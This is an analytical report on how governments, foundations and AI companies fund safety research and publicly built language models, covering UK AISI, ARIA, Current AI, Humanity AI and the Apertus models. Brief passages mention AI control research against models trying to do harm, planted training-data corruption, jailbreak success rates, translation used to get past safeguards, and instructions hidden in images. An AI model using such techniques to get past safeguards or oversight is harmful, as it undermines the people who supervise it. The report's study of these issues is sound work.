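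Several of the fund's advisers also have ties to AI organisations. Transformer noted at the launch that Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, whereas the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology listed him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Sydney Levine works at Google DeepMind, and Bengio founded LawZero, which won a grant. UK AISI says the advisers guide the fund's research focus, but that does not mean they vote on awards. AISI promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onwards. It could settle most doubts by publicly naming the selection board's members and recording who stepped aside for which application.

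The fund's subject suits the companies in any case, because they need ways to make very capable AI safe if they are to sell it. AISI did accept proposals on policy, but it also asked applicants to consider how their work met the needs of industry or regulators. Applicants who wanted to argue that nobody should build these systems might have struggled to meet that criterion.

### The second round

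When David Lammy, the deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced the first awards in February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said a second round would open that summer. UK AISI still expected this in March, when it told visitors to its *Our priority research areas* page to check back. By August, AISI's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, though AISI expected to run other academic grant programmes.

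AISI gave no reason in the notice. One likely explanation is that the money had run out, since the fund awarded more than £27 million in its first round, according to the same page. If so, a second round would have needed new contributions.

The fund had also lost some of the people who ran it. In June, Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that members of AISI's alignment team had joined researchers from Timaeus, a group working on alignment theory, to form a non-profit called Sequent, which has since become Resolution. Its founders include Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and Alex Holness-Tofts, who had led the fund's strategy and operations (MATS's *Alex Holness-Tofts*). In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons, that AISI had been his favourite job, and that he would stay on as an adviser.

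The timing suggests that the departures contributed to the decision, since in March AISI still expected a second round and by August it had dropped the idea. But no one involved has publicly linked the two, and AISI might have cancelled the round even without the departures.

The change does not cancel existing grant agreements. Projects that began in March 2026 and last six to 24 months would finish between September 2026 and March 2028. Teams with promising results may now have to look elsewhere for extra money, which AISI had warned from the start it could not guarantee. Some teams may also have lost the researcher who advised them. The 740 or so unsuccessful applicants are worse off, because AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and try again. Those at charities and companies may not qualify for AISI's academic programmes.

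Resolution could help some of them. Coefficient Giving has promised it $160 million (about £120 million), more than four times the size of the fund that Resolution's founders left. Of that, $52 million depends on Resolution's hiring and its need for compute. Resolution plans to pass a small part of the money to other researchers but has not said how much. It reached agreement with Coefficient Giving within six weeks of their first conversation, whereas the Alignment Project took nearly seven months from its launch to its first announced awards. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far, while the Alignment Project had more than a dozen.

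### Has company money captured AISI?

OpenAI's £5.6 million equals about 9% of AISI's annual budget, but it goes to outside researchers. None of the published terms suggests that it pays for AISI's staff or tests. If OpenAI had refused to contribute, AISI would have funded fewer projects but could have kept testing models.

Access to the models matters much more. UK AISI says it has access to leading models before their release and works closely with companies to support their decisions on safety. The companies give this access voluntarily, and if one of them withdrew it, no other supplier could replace it. AISI could still test the public version of the model after release, but that would be too late to warn the company about a flaw beforehand. It might also be unable to run tests with the company's safeguards switched off, which can show what the underlying model can do.

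The companies have reasons to keep working with AISI. It may find problems that their own staff have missed, and a company that shut it out might make ministers more interested in compulsory testing. This gives AISI some bargaining power, though only a serious dispute would show how much.

Shared background could also lead to capture. AISI has recruited senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Irving had worked at both. He recalled in *Reflections on AISI* that he had arrived believing most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside AI companies. He later called this "a bad take" and attributed it partly to having worked at one of them. At least in his case, working in government seems to have reduced the companies' influence on his views.

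The best evidence against capture is that AISI criticises its backers. In August and September 2026 it published critical findings on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, at least six months after OpenAI's grant and more than a year after Anthropic joined the fund. An institute that had traded silence for money or access would not have published them, and neither company had an effective veto over those particular results.

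The published reports are much weaker evidence about what AISI left out. A reader cannot tell from them whether AISI dropped another test, waited until after a launch to publish, or changed a sentence at the company's request. Companies may also not mind some of the criticism. A report that a model is dangerously good at breaking into computers is a warning, but customers also learn from it that the model is very capable. And the companies publish unflattering results about their own models, so an outside report may do them little harm.

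A comparison with companies that do not support the fund would be more informative. Google, for example, is not listed as a backer. If AISI tested Google's models as often as OpenAI's, published the results as quickly and described similar flaws in similar language, it would be hard to argue that the donations mattered. AISI could make this comparison possible by keeping a public list of the models it has tested, with the dates of each test and any report. It could also publish the terms on which companies grant access, including any right to see a draft report.

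Some evidence suggests influence in the opposite direction, from AISI to the developers. Irving wrote that no developer had defences in place when AISI began its research on AI control, which looks for ways to stop a model from doing harm even if the model is trying to. AISI's researchers had to simulate the defences before they could attack them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitors for this purpose. Other groups were working on the same problem, so AISI cannot take all the credit, and Irving did not claim it.

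When OpenAI and Microsoft joined the fund, Mark Boost, the chief executive of the British cloud company Civo, warned against depending on foreign technology companies that could gain "undue influence" over how Britain governs its data (Capacity's *OpenAI and Microsoft boost UK AI Alignment Project* (2026)). His company competes with Microsoft and AWS, so he has a commercial interest in the argument. His warning is also more about who owns data centres than about who tests models.

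### The budget and the change of name

Ministers have far more control over AISI than any company does. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so it has no legal independence from the government. In June 2025 the government gave it £240 million over four years (Civil Service World's *Spending Review*). DSIT's research plans show £66 million for AISI in 2025–26, then £60 million in each year to 2029–30. That is a cut of 9% followed by three years with no increase for inflation. The Treasury has since promised another £120 million, which would more than reverse the cut if AISI received it over the same period.

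The government also decides what AISI is for. It founded AISI as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to a note to Irving's *Why I joined AISI*. The United States dropped "safety" from the name of its own institute a few months later. The British government said AISI would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. It also set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing.

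The change most clearly reduced AISI's focus on bias. A researcher studying whether a model treated job applicants differently by race, for example, would have had less reason to expect AISI's help. But the change did not remove every social question, because Irving still described AISI in 2026 as a place to study large-scale effects on society.

Alignment work survived the change, and AISI launched its largest alignment fund five months later. The fund's two research questions help to explain how. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten "our collective security", so AISI presents a system that escapes its operators' control as a security problem, like a cyber-attack. Researchers in privacy or software security could also apply if they linked their work to the risks of AI. AISI had probably not changed its mind about alignment, but it now described the work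 in a way that matched what ministers wanted.

Government ministers made this selection openly. Outsiders can see no comparable effect on AISI's work from any donor to the Alignment Project.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI

ARIA, one of the Alignment Project's backers, funds risky research that it thinks would not happen otherwise. Its Safeguarded AI programme has £59 million, more than twice as much as the Alignment Project. A single director sets the programme's agenda. Until 2026 the director was David Dalrymple, a software engineer who had spent years developing the idea behind the programme.

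Dalrymple wanted an AI "gatekeeper" that would let a powerful system act only with a mathematical guarantee of safety. To run part of a power grid, for example, an AI might have to prove that its plan kept the chance of a blackout below an agreed limit. A small, trusted program would check the proof before the AI could act. This is stricter than LawZero's guardrail, which would estimate the chance of harm without proving it. But the proof would apply only to a mathematical model of the grid, so it wouldn't guarantee safety if the model left out something important.

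ARIA divided the work into three parts: tools for writing and checking the proofs, the machine learning needed to produce them, and trials in areas such as energy and medicine. It reserved £18 million, about 30% of the budget, for a single non-profit to do the machine learning. It opened the first phase of the competition for that money in April 2025 (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025)), and offered up to five teams funding for three and a half months to write full proposals.

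In November, shortly before the deadline for those proposals, ARIA cancelled the competition. Dalrymple explained why in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected, and he now thought ordinary commercial models would soon be able to do most of what he had planned to pay for. He told two colleagues he would probably choose no winner. One of them, ARIA's chief technology officer, asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple agreed, and so did the chief executive when they called him.

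Four people therefore redirected £18 million without asking a panel. ARIA broke no contract, because the first-phase awards had paid for proposals and did not guarantee a second phase. Still, the teams had spent months preparing for a prize that was then withdrawn. The Alignment Project's committees would have found it much harder to make such a change, but they might also have felt obliged to fund a winning project that nobody needed.

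The money went to the proof tools. Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, later took over as director, and Dalrymple became its technical adviser. In *Safeguarded AI*, a revised plan from May 2026, Ammann added a second reason for the new direction. The original hope was to persuade countries that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper, but she judged that timely international agreement had become less likely. The aim is now to make society more resilient, starting with computer security.

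ARIA also dropped the planned second phase of the trials. It let the existing trial projects run to their agreed end and considered extending a few of the best (ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*). ARIA did not change the contracts for the proof tools when Ammann took over. It is now looking for teams to build important security software and prove that it works as intended, while a separate team tries to break it. The programme is due to end in 2027.

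ARIA's main argument for cancelling the machine-learning competition seems sound, because a public agency should not spend £18 million on abilities that companies are about to sell anyway. But the competition would also have created a well-funded non-profit that ARIA required to have strong governance and security, which commercial progress does not provide. The proof tools will instead depend on models from the AI companies. ARIA plans to release the tools free and hopes that those companies will use them to train better models.

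## Current AI, a partnership of France, foundations and technology companies

France tried a different arrangement with Current AI from Britain's Alignment Project, in which companies added money to a government-run fund. Current AI is a non-profit that pays for open datasets, free software and ways of holding AI developers to account. Its donors include the French government, charitable foundations, Google and the American software company Salesforce. It launched at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 with $400 million in commitments, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. By mid-2026 it had paid about $3.2 million to its first four grantees, or 0.8% of the money promised at launch.

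### Who promised what

Current AI's *Governments, philanthropies and tech companies launch new partnership* (2025) names seven core partners but gives only a combined funding total. The partners are France, Google, Salesforce, the Ford, MacArthur and Patrick J. McGovern foundations, and AI Collaborative, which belongs to the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. According to Stanciuc's *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI* (2026), France's share was €100 million. That was worth about $104 million at the time, just over a quarter of the total.

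The other partners therefore account for nearly $300 million. Google and Salesforce may each have promised tens of millions, or far less. A second group, called "supporters", includes Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models, and the grocery delivery company Instacart. Kahn (2025), in *France, tech companies and philanthropies back $400 million foundation*, took the label as a sign that the supporters had committed less than the core partners, though they may have committed no money. Eleven business figures also signed an open letter of support. Some of them, such as Arthur Mensch of the French developer Mistral, ran companies that stood to gain from public backing for open AI.

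The launch announcement does not separate cash from services. President Emmanuel Macron promised that Current AI would give its partners access to computing power, which Google sells and could provide directly. If Google did so, part of the $400 million might be computing credits rather than cash.

The other governments' promises are even vaguer. Current AI listed nine country partners, including France, and described eight governments as "committed to supporting the partnership", which could mean money or just an endorsement. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* also counted India, which is not on that list. It is also unclear whether Current AI started with 400 million euros or 400 million dollars. Clara Chappaz, then France's minister for AI, gave the figure in euros to a parliamentary committee in March 2025, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025), and a French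 foreign ministry memo does the same. That would have been about $435 million when Chappaz spoke. The correct figure is probably $400 million, since both Current AI and the MacArthur Foundation used it.

The total has barely changed since. In July 2025, Current AI (2025) described its backing as "over $400 million", and Stanciuc reported much the same a year later. By then, 17 of Current AI's 60 months had passed and it had reached about 16% of its goal, almost all of it on the first day.

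### Who controls it

Chappaz called Current AI a mixed public and private foundation, but a biography of its founder, Martin Tisné, on geopolitique.eu describes it as an association. Under French law, donors to a foundation permanently give up their money for a stated purpose, while an association belongs to its members, and its statutes set out who may join, who votes and who appoints or removes the board. A state or company donor could therefore have a vote on grants, a veto or no formal power. The launch announcement ranks the partners but attaches no rights to the ranks. French associations have to file their statutes with the local authorities, where anyone may read them, so if Current AI registered as one, its statutes should show what power its donors have.

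Tisné chairs Current AI's board and is also the chief executive of AI Collaborative, one of its core funders. At the Paris summit he was France's special envoy for public-interest AI, so he represented one donor and ran another while founding the organisation that both were funding. These overlapping roles are not improper in themselves, and without him there might have been no fund. But his position gives AI Collaborative a place in decisions about how Current AI spends its money, whatever rules the statutes set for donors. Google and Salesforce have no such role in the launch announcement.

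Current AI appointed an interim committee in May 2025 and began looking for its first chief executive in July. The job went to Ayah Bdeir, who had run AI strategy at Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser. She said of the donors, "They're not investors, they're funders," meaning that none of them expects a financial return. That frees her from pressure to make a profit, but donors may still want Current AI to support particular projects.

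France has aims of its own. The foreign ministry's memo lists the creation of standards that favour French organisations among the priorities of French AI diplomacy. In a paper on projects for Africa, the French government announces that the third phase of Pionniers de l'IA, a state programme for AI innovation, will open in "strategic partnership" with Current AI. The government is thus both a donor and a partner, and it has linked Current AI to its policy in Africa. This might mean only that the two want the same things, and the funding agreement would be better evidence of whether France has influence over Current AI. French authorities that give an association more than €23,000 in a year must sign an agreement setting out the purpose and terms, which the public can ask to see. If France paid its €100 million as an ordinary subsidy, a written request might show whether the terms mention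 safety.

### From pledge to payment

Current AI took about 17 months to begin substantial spending. The Alignment Project, whose organisers already worked for a government institute, announced its first awards within seven months. Some delay was reasonable, because a new body has to hire staff, open accounts and agree rules with its donors before it can responsibly give away millions. The $3.2 million leaves out salaries and the cost of Current AI's own products, so its total spending must be higher.

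How bad 0.8% looks depends on the type of fund. Kahn described the $400 million as an endowment, which strictly means money that a charity invests so that it can spend the returns. An endowment of that size earning 4% would yield $16 million a year, of which $3.2 million is a fifth. But a five-year fundraising goal suggests that Current AI plans to spend the $400 million itself, in which case it has hardly started spending.

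The payment schedule would also show how much power the donors have kept. If they have already transferred the money, they have little influence over Current AI until it asks for more. If each pays only when Current AI needs cash for a new project, any of them can show disapproval by paying late. In a job advertisement, *Interim Chief of Staff*, Current AI claims to have "already raised hundreds of millions", but fundraisers use "raised" for pledges as well as payments.

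The first four grants averaged about $800,000. One of the recipients appears to be the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which supports datasets and tools for languages that today's AI handles badly. The hub also has support from outside Current AI. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* describes a joint programme with the hub, the Gates Foundation and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google may therefore be supporting the hub both through Current AI and through this programme.

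### Data, openness and accountability

Current AI works in three areas. One is data, where it wants to open up collections in fields such as health, education and the media. Tisné told Kahn that the main obstacle to public-interest AI was a shortage of data rather than computing power, because governments hold much of what researchers need and the public cannot easily use it. A hospital system's scans might help to train a model that detects cancer, for example, but somebody would first have to remove the patients' names and control who could see the images. The results would be open to everyone, including the technology companies. Better data in Hausa or Bengali would help small local developers and also help Google sell its models in Nigeria and India.

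Openness covers common standards and free tools. Mitchell Baker of the Mozilla Foundation told Computer Weekly that openness was essential to AI safety. Outside researchers can examine an open model more thoroughly than one they can reach only through a company's website. However, anyone who downloads a model can also remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot recall it. Governments that fund open language models face the same problem. It matters less for some models than others, and criminals would gain little from one that only recognises diseased crops. Tisné wants Current AI to support small models built for specific uses, which he argues developers can check more easily for bias. These arguments are weaker for small general-purpose models, because people can use them in ways their developers never considered.

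Current AI addresses safety mainly under accountability, which covers transparency, audits of models and datasets, and public debate. It also named "trust and safety" as a focus, a phrase that technology companies generally use for dealing with fraud, abuse and harmful content. Its description of audits is broad enough to include testing whether a model rejects female job applicants more often than male ones, or whether it helps people make weapons. But the launch announcement does not mention alignment or the testing of advanced models before release, which are the main concerns of LawZero and the UK AI Security Institute.

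France and its partners created Current AI as a fund for access and fairness, in which safety is one subject among many. That focus was partly France's choice. In its memo, the foreign ministry explains that France wanted to broaden the international discussion of AI beyond risks, and it lists Current AI among the results. The influence came from choosing what the fund would support, before there was a recipient to instruct.

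### Would anyone test the products?

Current AI also builds technology itself. It worked with Bhashini, the Indian government's language technology programme, to build a small device that runs AI without an internet connection. Stanciuc gives the example of a farmer in rural India who photographs a dying plant and wants advice in her own language. A Bhashini manager told Rest of World that the device worked as accurately offline as online.

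Accuracy in a language is only part of safety. If the underlying model recommends a dangerous dose of pesticide, a perfect translation makes the farmer more likely to use that dose. Working offline keeps her questions private and lets her use the device where there is no signal, but nobody can notice a pattern of harmful answers or correct the model until she reconnects.

Current AI and Bhashini plan to publish the device's designs. Andrew Tergis, a Current AI engineer, hopes that anyone will be able to connect to the device, write their own application and load "any number of models" onto it. Users would therefore learn little from a safety test of the original model about one loaded later. Current AI could still test the models it supplies, publish the results and make the safest one the default. It could do more with its other product, an open chatbot, if it runs the service itself, because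 it could correct a fault for every user at once.

Neither the launch announcement nor the MacArthur Foundation's account of the partnership includes a requirement to test the safety of grantees' work or Current AI's own. The grant agreements may contain one. A sensible requirement would vary with the project, since a collection of recorded speech needs checks on consent and privacy, while a medical chatbot needs tests by doctors.

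### Humanity AI and the difference donors make

Ten American foundations have pledged $500 million over five years to Humanity AI, a fund with no government or AI company among its pooled donors. It is a useful comparison with Current AI because Ford, MacArthur and Omidyar's philanthropy back both funds. In May 2026, the Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* made the fund sound further along than it was. Only $8 million of that, or 1.6% of the pledge, went to named organisations. The other $10 million was for an open call that did not begin until September.

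Ten organisations received $500,000 each. They include the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's effects on workers, the climate and government; TechEquity, which campaigns to hold technology companies to account; and the Pulitzer Center, which helps journalists report on AI. The remaining $3 million pays for AI Civics, a project led by the research institute Data & Society that will begin with community discussions in public libraries.

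Humanity AI pays many of the industry's critics, whereas Current AI has so far been more visible for building technology. That is roughly what one would expect if Google helps to finance Current AI but not Humanity AI, since a company has little reason to fund campaigns against itself. But the difference could also arise because Humanity AI funds work in the United States, while Current AI has a global remit and a government sponsor that wants practical results abroad. The foundations that support both may be using Current AI for technology and Humanity AI for advocacy. Four grants are also too few to reveal a pattern. A better test would be whether Current AI ever pays for a critical audit of Google's models.

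Companies are kept out of the pool, but they can still have ties to its grantees. One of the $500,000 grants went to the Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and campaigners and has people from Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI on its board. Tisné is also on the board, as is Lori McGlinchey, who directs Ford's technology programme and spoke for the foundation when it announced the grant. She may have stepped aside from the decision, but the announcement does not mention it. Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* explains that the organisation treats its main corporate funding as general support, so a company cannot pay for a particular programme. This rules out one kind of written condition, though a company could still stop giving.

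The two funds look more alike on technical safety. Humanity AI was independent of AI companies and free to fund safety testing, but none of its first grants was specifically for testing advanced models or for alignment research. The foundations were more interested in rights, work and public debate.

The open call continues in that direction. Humanity AI (2026) invited American non-profits to propose community-led projects on education, work or the arts, including projects that challenge AI or do without it. The funding is small compared with the $50 million that the OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced for 163 American non-profits three weeks later. Humanity AI set one preference about the technology, giving priority to projects that use open models over closed ones. A school project built on a closed model could therefore rank below one using an open model, even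 if the closed model had gone through more safety tests.

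## Language models built with public money

Current AI's open chatbot runs on Apertus, according to Petersen's *Apertus becomes the foundation model of Current AI’s new chatbot*. Two Swiss public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. It comes in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The public sector both funded and developed Apertus, so it could have set almost any safety rule it wanted.

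### Who paid for Apertus

Most of the support came as computing time. EPFL's *Apertus* reports that CSCS provided more than 10 million GPU hours (one GPU hour is one hour's use of one AI chip) on its supercomputer, Alps, for Apertus and some more specialised models. The ETH Board, which oversees both universities, also paid, and the largest outside partner was Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state. EPFL's *Swiss AI Initiative* puts the ETH Domain's contribution at 20 million Swiss francs, but that funds the whole research programme, not just Apertus.

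The main training run of the larger model used about 6 million GPU hours. The electricity alone cost more than a million francs, according to SATW's *Compliant by design*. Nobody paid a market price for the GPU hours, but *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025), a proposal for a multinational public AI company, values 100,000 GPU hours at about $150,000. At that rate the run was worth about $9 million, not counting failed runs, smaller experiments or the salaries of more than 100 scientists. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9 million on compute in under five hours.

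EPFL's announcement mentions no safety condition on any of this support. A formal condition might have seemed odd, since the ETH Board supervises the universities it was paying and ETH Zurich runs CSCS. Swisscom had a commercial interest in Apertus, which it offered to its business customers from the day of release.

### Openness and lawful data

Many developers call a model open when they have released only its weights, the finished set of parameters. The Swiss team also released its training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts for rebuilding the training data. *Apertus*, the model's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), says this openness suits a project based in public institutions. The openness has already been useful for research, because the team planted a small amount of corrupted text in the training data and published that text so that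 others can study how an attacker might tamper with a model.

The Swiss team took unusual care over copyright. Website owners can use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that copy web pages, to stay away. Most datasets leave out only the pages that were blocked when they were copied, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have its 2019 articles in them. The team checked the files as they stood in January 2025 and removed the sites that blocked crawlers from all its data back to 2013. This removed about 8% of its English text and 4% of its text in other languages.

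The team checked the largest one million English domains and the largest one million others, and it kept a site's text if it could find no robots.txt file. This protects owners who opted out, but not those who never knew they had to, or authors whose articles somebody has copied to another site. To protect privacy, the team's software replaced email addresses, internet addresses and bank account numbers, but it left names and home addresses in the text.

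The team also tried to stop Apertus from repeating its training text verbatim. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and adjusting its parameters when it is wrong. Apertus skipped the adjustment for 2% of tokens. The software chose which tokens to skip based on the 50 tokens before each one, so it skipped the same tokens every time a passage reappeared, and the model could not memorize the whole passage. To test this, the researchers inserted passages from old books into the training data, some of them 128 times. The finished model could continue these passages no better than ones it had never seen.

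Apertus reproduced 22 of 10,672 test passages nearly word for word, all from famous works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many copies of these works with different line breaks, and the line breaks affect which words the software skips. Apertus might reproduce a much-copied news article or song lyric for the same reason.

### A charter of Swiss values

For controversial subjects, the Apertus team wrote a Swiss AI Charter of 11 articles, on matters such as accuracy, courtesy, preventing harm and respecting people's choices. The team used another language model to score possible answers from 1 to 9 on how well they followed the charter, then trained Apertus to favour the higher-scoring ones.

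The team surveyed 163 Swiss residents about the charter. After excluding neutral answers and people who failed an attention check, it found that an average of 97% agreed with each article. Such high agreement is unsurprising, since few people want a chatbot to be rude or inaccurate. Asking people to rank the articles was more informative. They put verified facts and sound reasoning well ahead of everything else, and gave less weight to long-term sustainability and collective decision-making.

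One article directly addresses the fears that led to LawZero, requiring the AI to leave control with humans and to show no self-preservation or power-seeking. The safety benchmarks in the technical report do not test whether Apertus meets these requirements.

### The safety tests and their results

Hernández-Cano and colleagues ran five safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. The table shows results from four of them, followed by two measures of ability, for the larger Apertus and four models of broadly similar size. OLMo 2 comes from the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit. EuroLLM is a European research project with EU funding. Meta makes Llama, and the Chinese company Alibaba makes Qwen. All figures are percentages.

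| Test | Apertus 70B | OLMo 2 32B | EuroLLM 22B (preview) | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench: harmful requests that succeed (lower is better) | 31.9 | 22.5 | 8.0 | 38.8 | 10.6 |
| HarmBench, plain requests only | 10.3 | 9.7 | 5.3 | 24.7 | 13.1 |
| HarmBench, human-written jailbreaks only | 36.2 | 25.1 | 8.5 | 41.6 | 10.1 |
| BBQ: avoiding social bias (higher is better) | 67.4 | 76.6 | 66.3 | 72.0 | 70.8 |
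| ToxiGen: recognising veiled abuse (higher is better) | 70.3 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 87.4 | 86.2 |
| RealToxicityPrompts: toxic replies (lower is better) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| MMLU: general knowledge (higher is better) | 69.6 | 77.9 | 65.3 | 87.5 | 86.6 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science (higher is better) | 30.6 | 35.0 | 29.0 | 59.6 | 46.9 |

Apertus rarely produces abuse unprompted, and only about one in ten plain requests for help with something harmful succeeded. Jailbreaks, which are prompts written to trick a model into ignoring its rules, succeeded more than one time in three.

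The developers did not try to fix this. They argued that anyone who downloads the weights can remove a model's refusals with further training, and that too much caution would make the model less useful. They left protection against jailbreaks to whoever runs the model. Refusals cannot stop a skilled attacker who has the weights, but they still matter for most people, who use a model through somebody else's website and cannot retrain it. Only 8.5% of jailbreaks succeeded against EuroLLM, which suggests that a publicly funded model of similar ability can resist them much better. The Swiss score therefore looks more like the developers' choice than a result of limited money.

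The fifth benchmark, LinguaSafe, covers 12 languages. People can sometimes get around a model's safeguards by translating a request, but Apertus did about equally well in each language. On requests involving harm and misuse, its scores ranged from 40.6 to 42.4, where lower is better. However, the training data contains 1,811 languages, and most of them have no safety benchmarks.

The team also tested the model by hand on subjects including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, medical disinformation, and propaganda in less common languages. It found room for improvement but nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release". These spot checks by the developers themselves are weaker evidence than a trial that measures whether amateurs get further with the model than without it, or a test by a body such as AISI.

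Apertus's limited abilities make this light testing easier to defend. It scored 30.6% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level biology, chemistry and physics with four options per question, where guessing would score 25%. A model that can barely answer such questions is unlikely to give much help to somebody making a weapon. The better-performing Llama and Qwen models were already free to download, so an attacker had little reason to choose Apertus.

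Other risks, such as fraud, require only fluent text, not an expert model. Apertus is unusually good at languages that other models handle badly. It beat Llama 3.3 at translating between German and all six tested varieties of Romansh, a language spoken by a small minority in Switzerland. Writing convincing scams or propaganda in such languages used to require someone who spoke them, so the manual checks on propaganda were probably well chosen, though a systematic test would have been better.

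The technical report warns that people should deploy Apertus only after "extensive use-case alignment and additional testing". Yet the public could chat with it on the day of release through Public AI, a non-commercial service that set aside more than 115,000 GPU hours to run it, according to Public AI's *With love, from Switzerland* (2025). The Swiss canton of Ticino now uses it to translate sensitive documents. Jailbreaks pose little risk in a translation tool for civil servants, but anyone can use Current AI's chatbot. Under the developers' division of labour, Current AI has to supply the missing protection because EPFL does not operate that chatbot.

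The next version needed new tests. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the new model understands images and audio and is better at reasoning and using software tools. Attackers can also hide instructions in images, and a model that can use tools can act on bad instructions as well as write bad answers.

### OLMo and OpenEuroLLM

The Allen Institute, founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, started its OLMo models with philanthropic money. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and NVIDIA announced about $152 million for the institute to build open models for scientific research. The NSF promised $75 million, and NVIDIA promised $77 million, largely in computing equipment and software. NVIDIA sells chips, so it benefits when more researchers build on its hardware.

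The award cannot explain anything in the table, because the institute had already released OLMo 2, with open weights, data and code, before the money arrived. OLMo 2 did better than Apertus on HarmBench, BBQ and ToxiGen. The government chose a developer whose practices it liked, and the award may help preserve them. That would be a real effect, because full openness has become harder to afford. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on the new Swiss model, describes fully open models as increasingly rare and still less capable than those that release only weights. The institute now depends partly on a federal agency, while other American scientists have lost grants.

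OpenEuroLLM, which is separate from EuroLLM, is a project by about 20 European universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for the EU's languages. It began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe programme. Its early releases included small reference models for comparing training data and methods, which do not compete with Apertus.

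The EU funds such projects under a standard grant agreement. Besides the usual accounting duties, recipients must obey EU law, respect ethical principles and protect sensitive information. OpenEuroLLM's partners also promised models that follow the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Developers who offer general-purpose models in the EU must follow the Act even without a grant, so the agreement mostly adds a second penalty for breaking it, the loss of the money.

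The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data, the subjects on which Apertus's developers are most careful. It requires tests for dangerous abilities only for models with "systemic risk", which it presumes when training takes more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations. Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate 6.74 × 10<sup>24</sup> for the larger Apertus, about two thirds of the threshold. By the same arithmetic, the additional training for Apertus 1.5 brings the total to roughly 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>. A public developer could therefore comply with the Act without testing a model of this size for jailbreaks.

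Providers of public supercomputers could set stricter terms, because developers can't train a model without compute. EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and European governments share supercomputers, generally reserves its free research time for civilian projects. It assesses proposals for scientific quality and expects users to acknowledge its support, report on their work and publish the results. Computing centres' security rules mostly protect the machine and its data, for example by forbidding shared accounts. Ethics reviews tend to focus on matters such as personal data and research on people. A team could meet all these terms and still release a model it had never tested for harmful answers.

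### Should governments own an AI developer?

Some writers want governments to go further and build public models as infrastructure, like roads. In *Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*, published on Schneier on Security in March 2026, the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders urged Canada to follow Switzerland's example. They feared that Canada's C$2 billion for computing would mostly benefit American companies. They argued that a public developer could let citizens decide questions that companies now settle in secret, such as how to treat copyrighted work or whether the police may use a model.

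Their main example was a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence, and employees wanted to alert the police, but the company did not. The case shows a private company making a decision of great public importance, but public ownership would not make that decision easy. Nick Felker, a reader of the essay, asked whether a national chatbot would mean secret surveillance of every resident. And if the attacker had downloaded a model such as Apertus and run it at home, nobody would have seen the conversations.

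Schneier and Sanders consider Apertus good enough for most purposes, though they put it a year or two behind the big companies' models. Tan and colleagues disagree, rating Swiss AI and OpenEuroLLM as uncompetitive and complaining that governments have paid for many models that hardly anyone uses. They propose following the example of Airbus, which European governments created because none of their national aircraft manufacturers could compete alone with Boeing. Countries such as Canada, Germany, Japan and Switzerland would train advanced models together, and a national body in each country would adapt them to local languages and run them.

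People committed to the idea wrote both essays. Tan also leads the service that offers Apertus to the public, and the Future of Life Institute, one of LawZero's donors, paid for his work on the paper.

The obvious objection is the cost, which Tan and colleagues estimate at around $2 billion for a leading model, more than Canada's entire five-year computing budget. They reply that countries should pool what they already spend and begin with ten people, two laboratories and existing open models. They also say the company should have a plan for shutting down if it fails to grow. This is a sensible way to start, but it defers the expense, because a company competing with OpenAI would eventually need the $2 billion, and then the same amount again for the next model.

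Both supporters and opponents of publicly funded models worry about political control. Tan and colleagues fear that governments would favour their own national firms, as they have in other European industrial projects, and propose banning permanent national quotas. A minister might also press a public developer to make its chatbot's answers more favourable to the government. Publishing the training data and the charter, as the Swiss team did, would make crude interference easier to spot, but it would not reveal a phone call asking the developer to postpone an awkward test.

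Released model weights are harder to safeguard because nobody can recall them. The Swiss team cleaned its data before training, since safeguards added later can be removed. But its toxicity filter screened for prejudice, violence and abuse in nine languages and removed the worst-scoring 5% of documents, so an article on the chemistry of nerve agents would probably pass.

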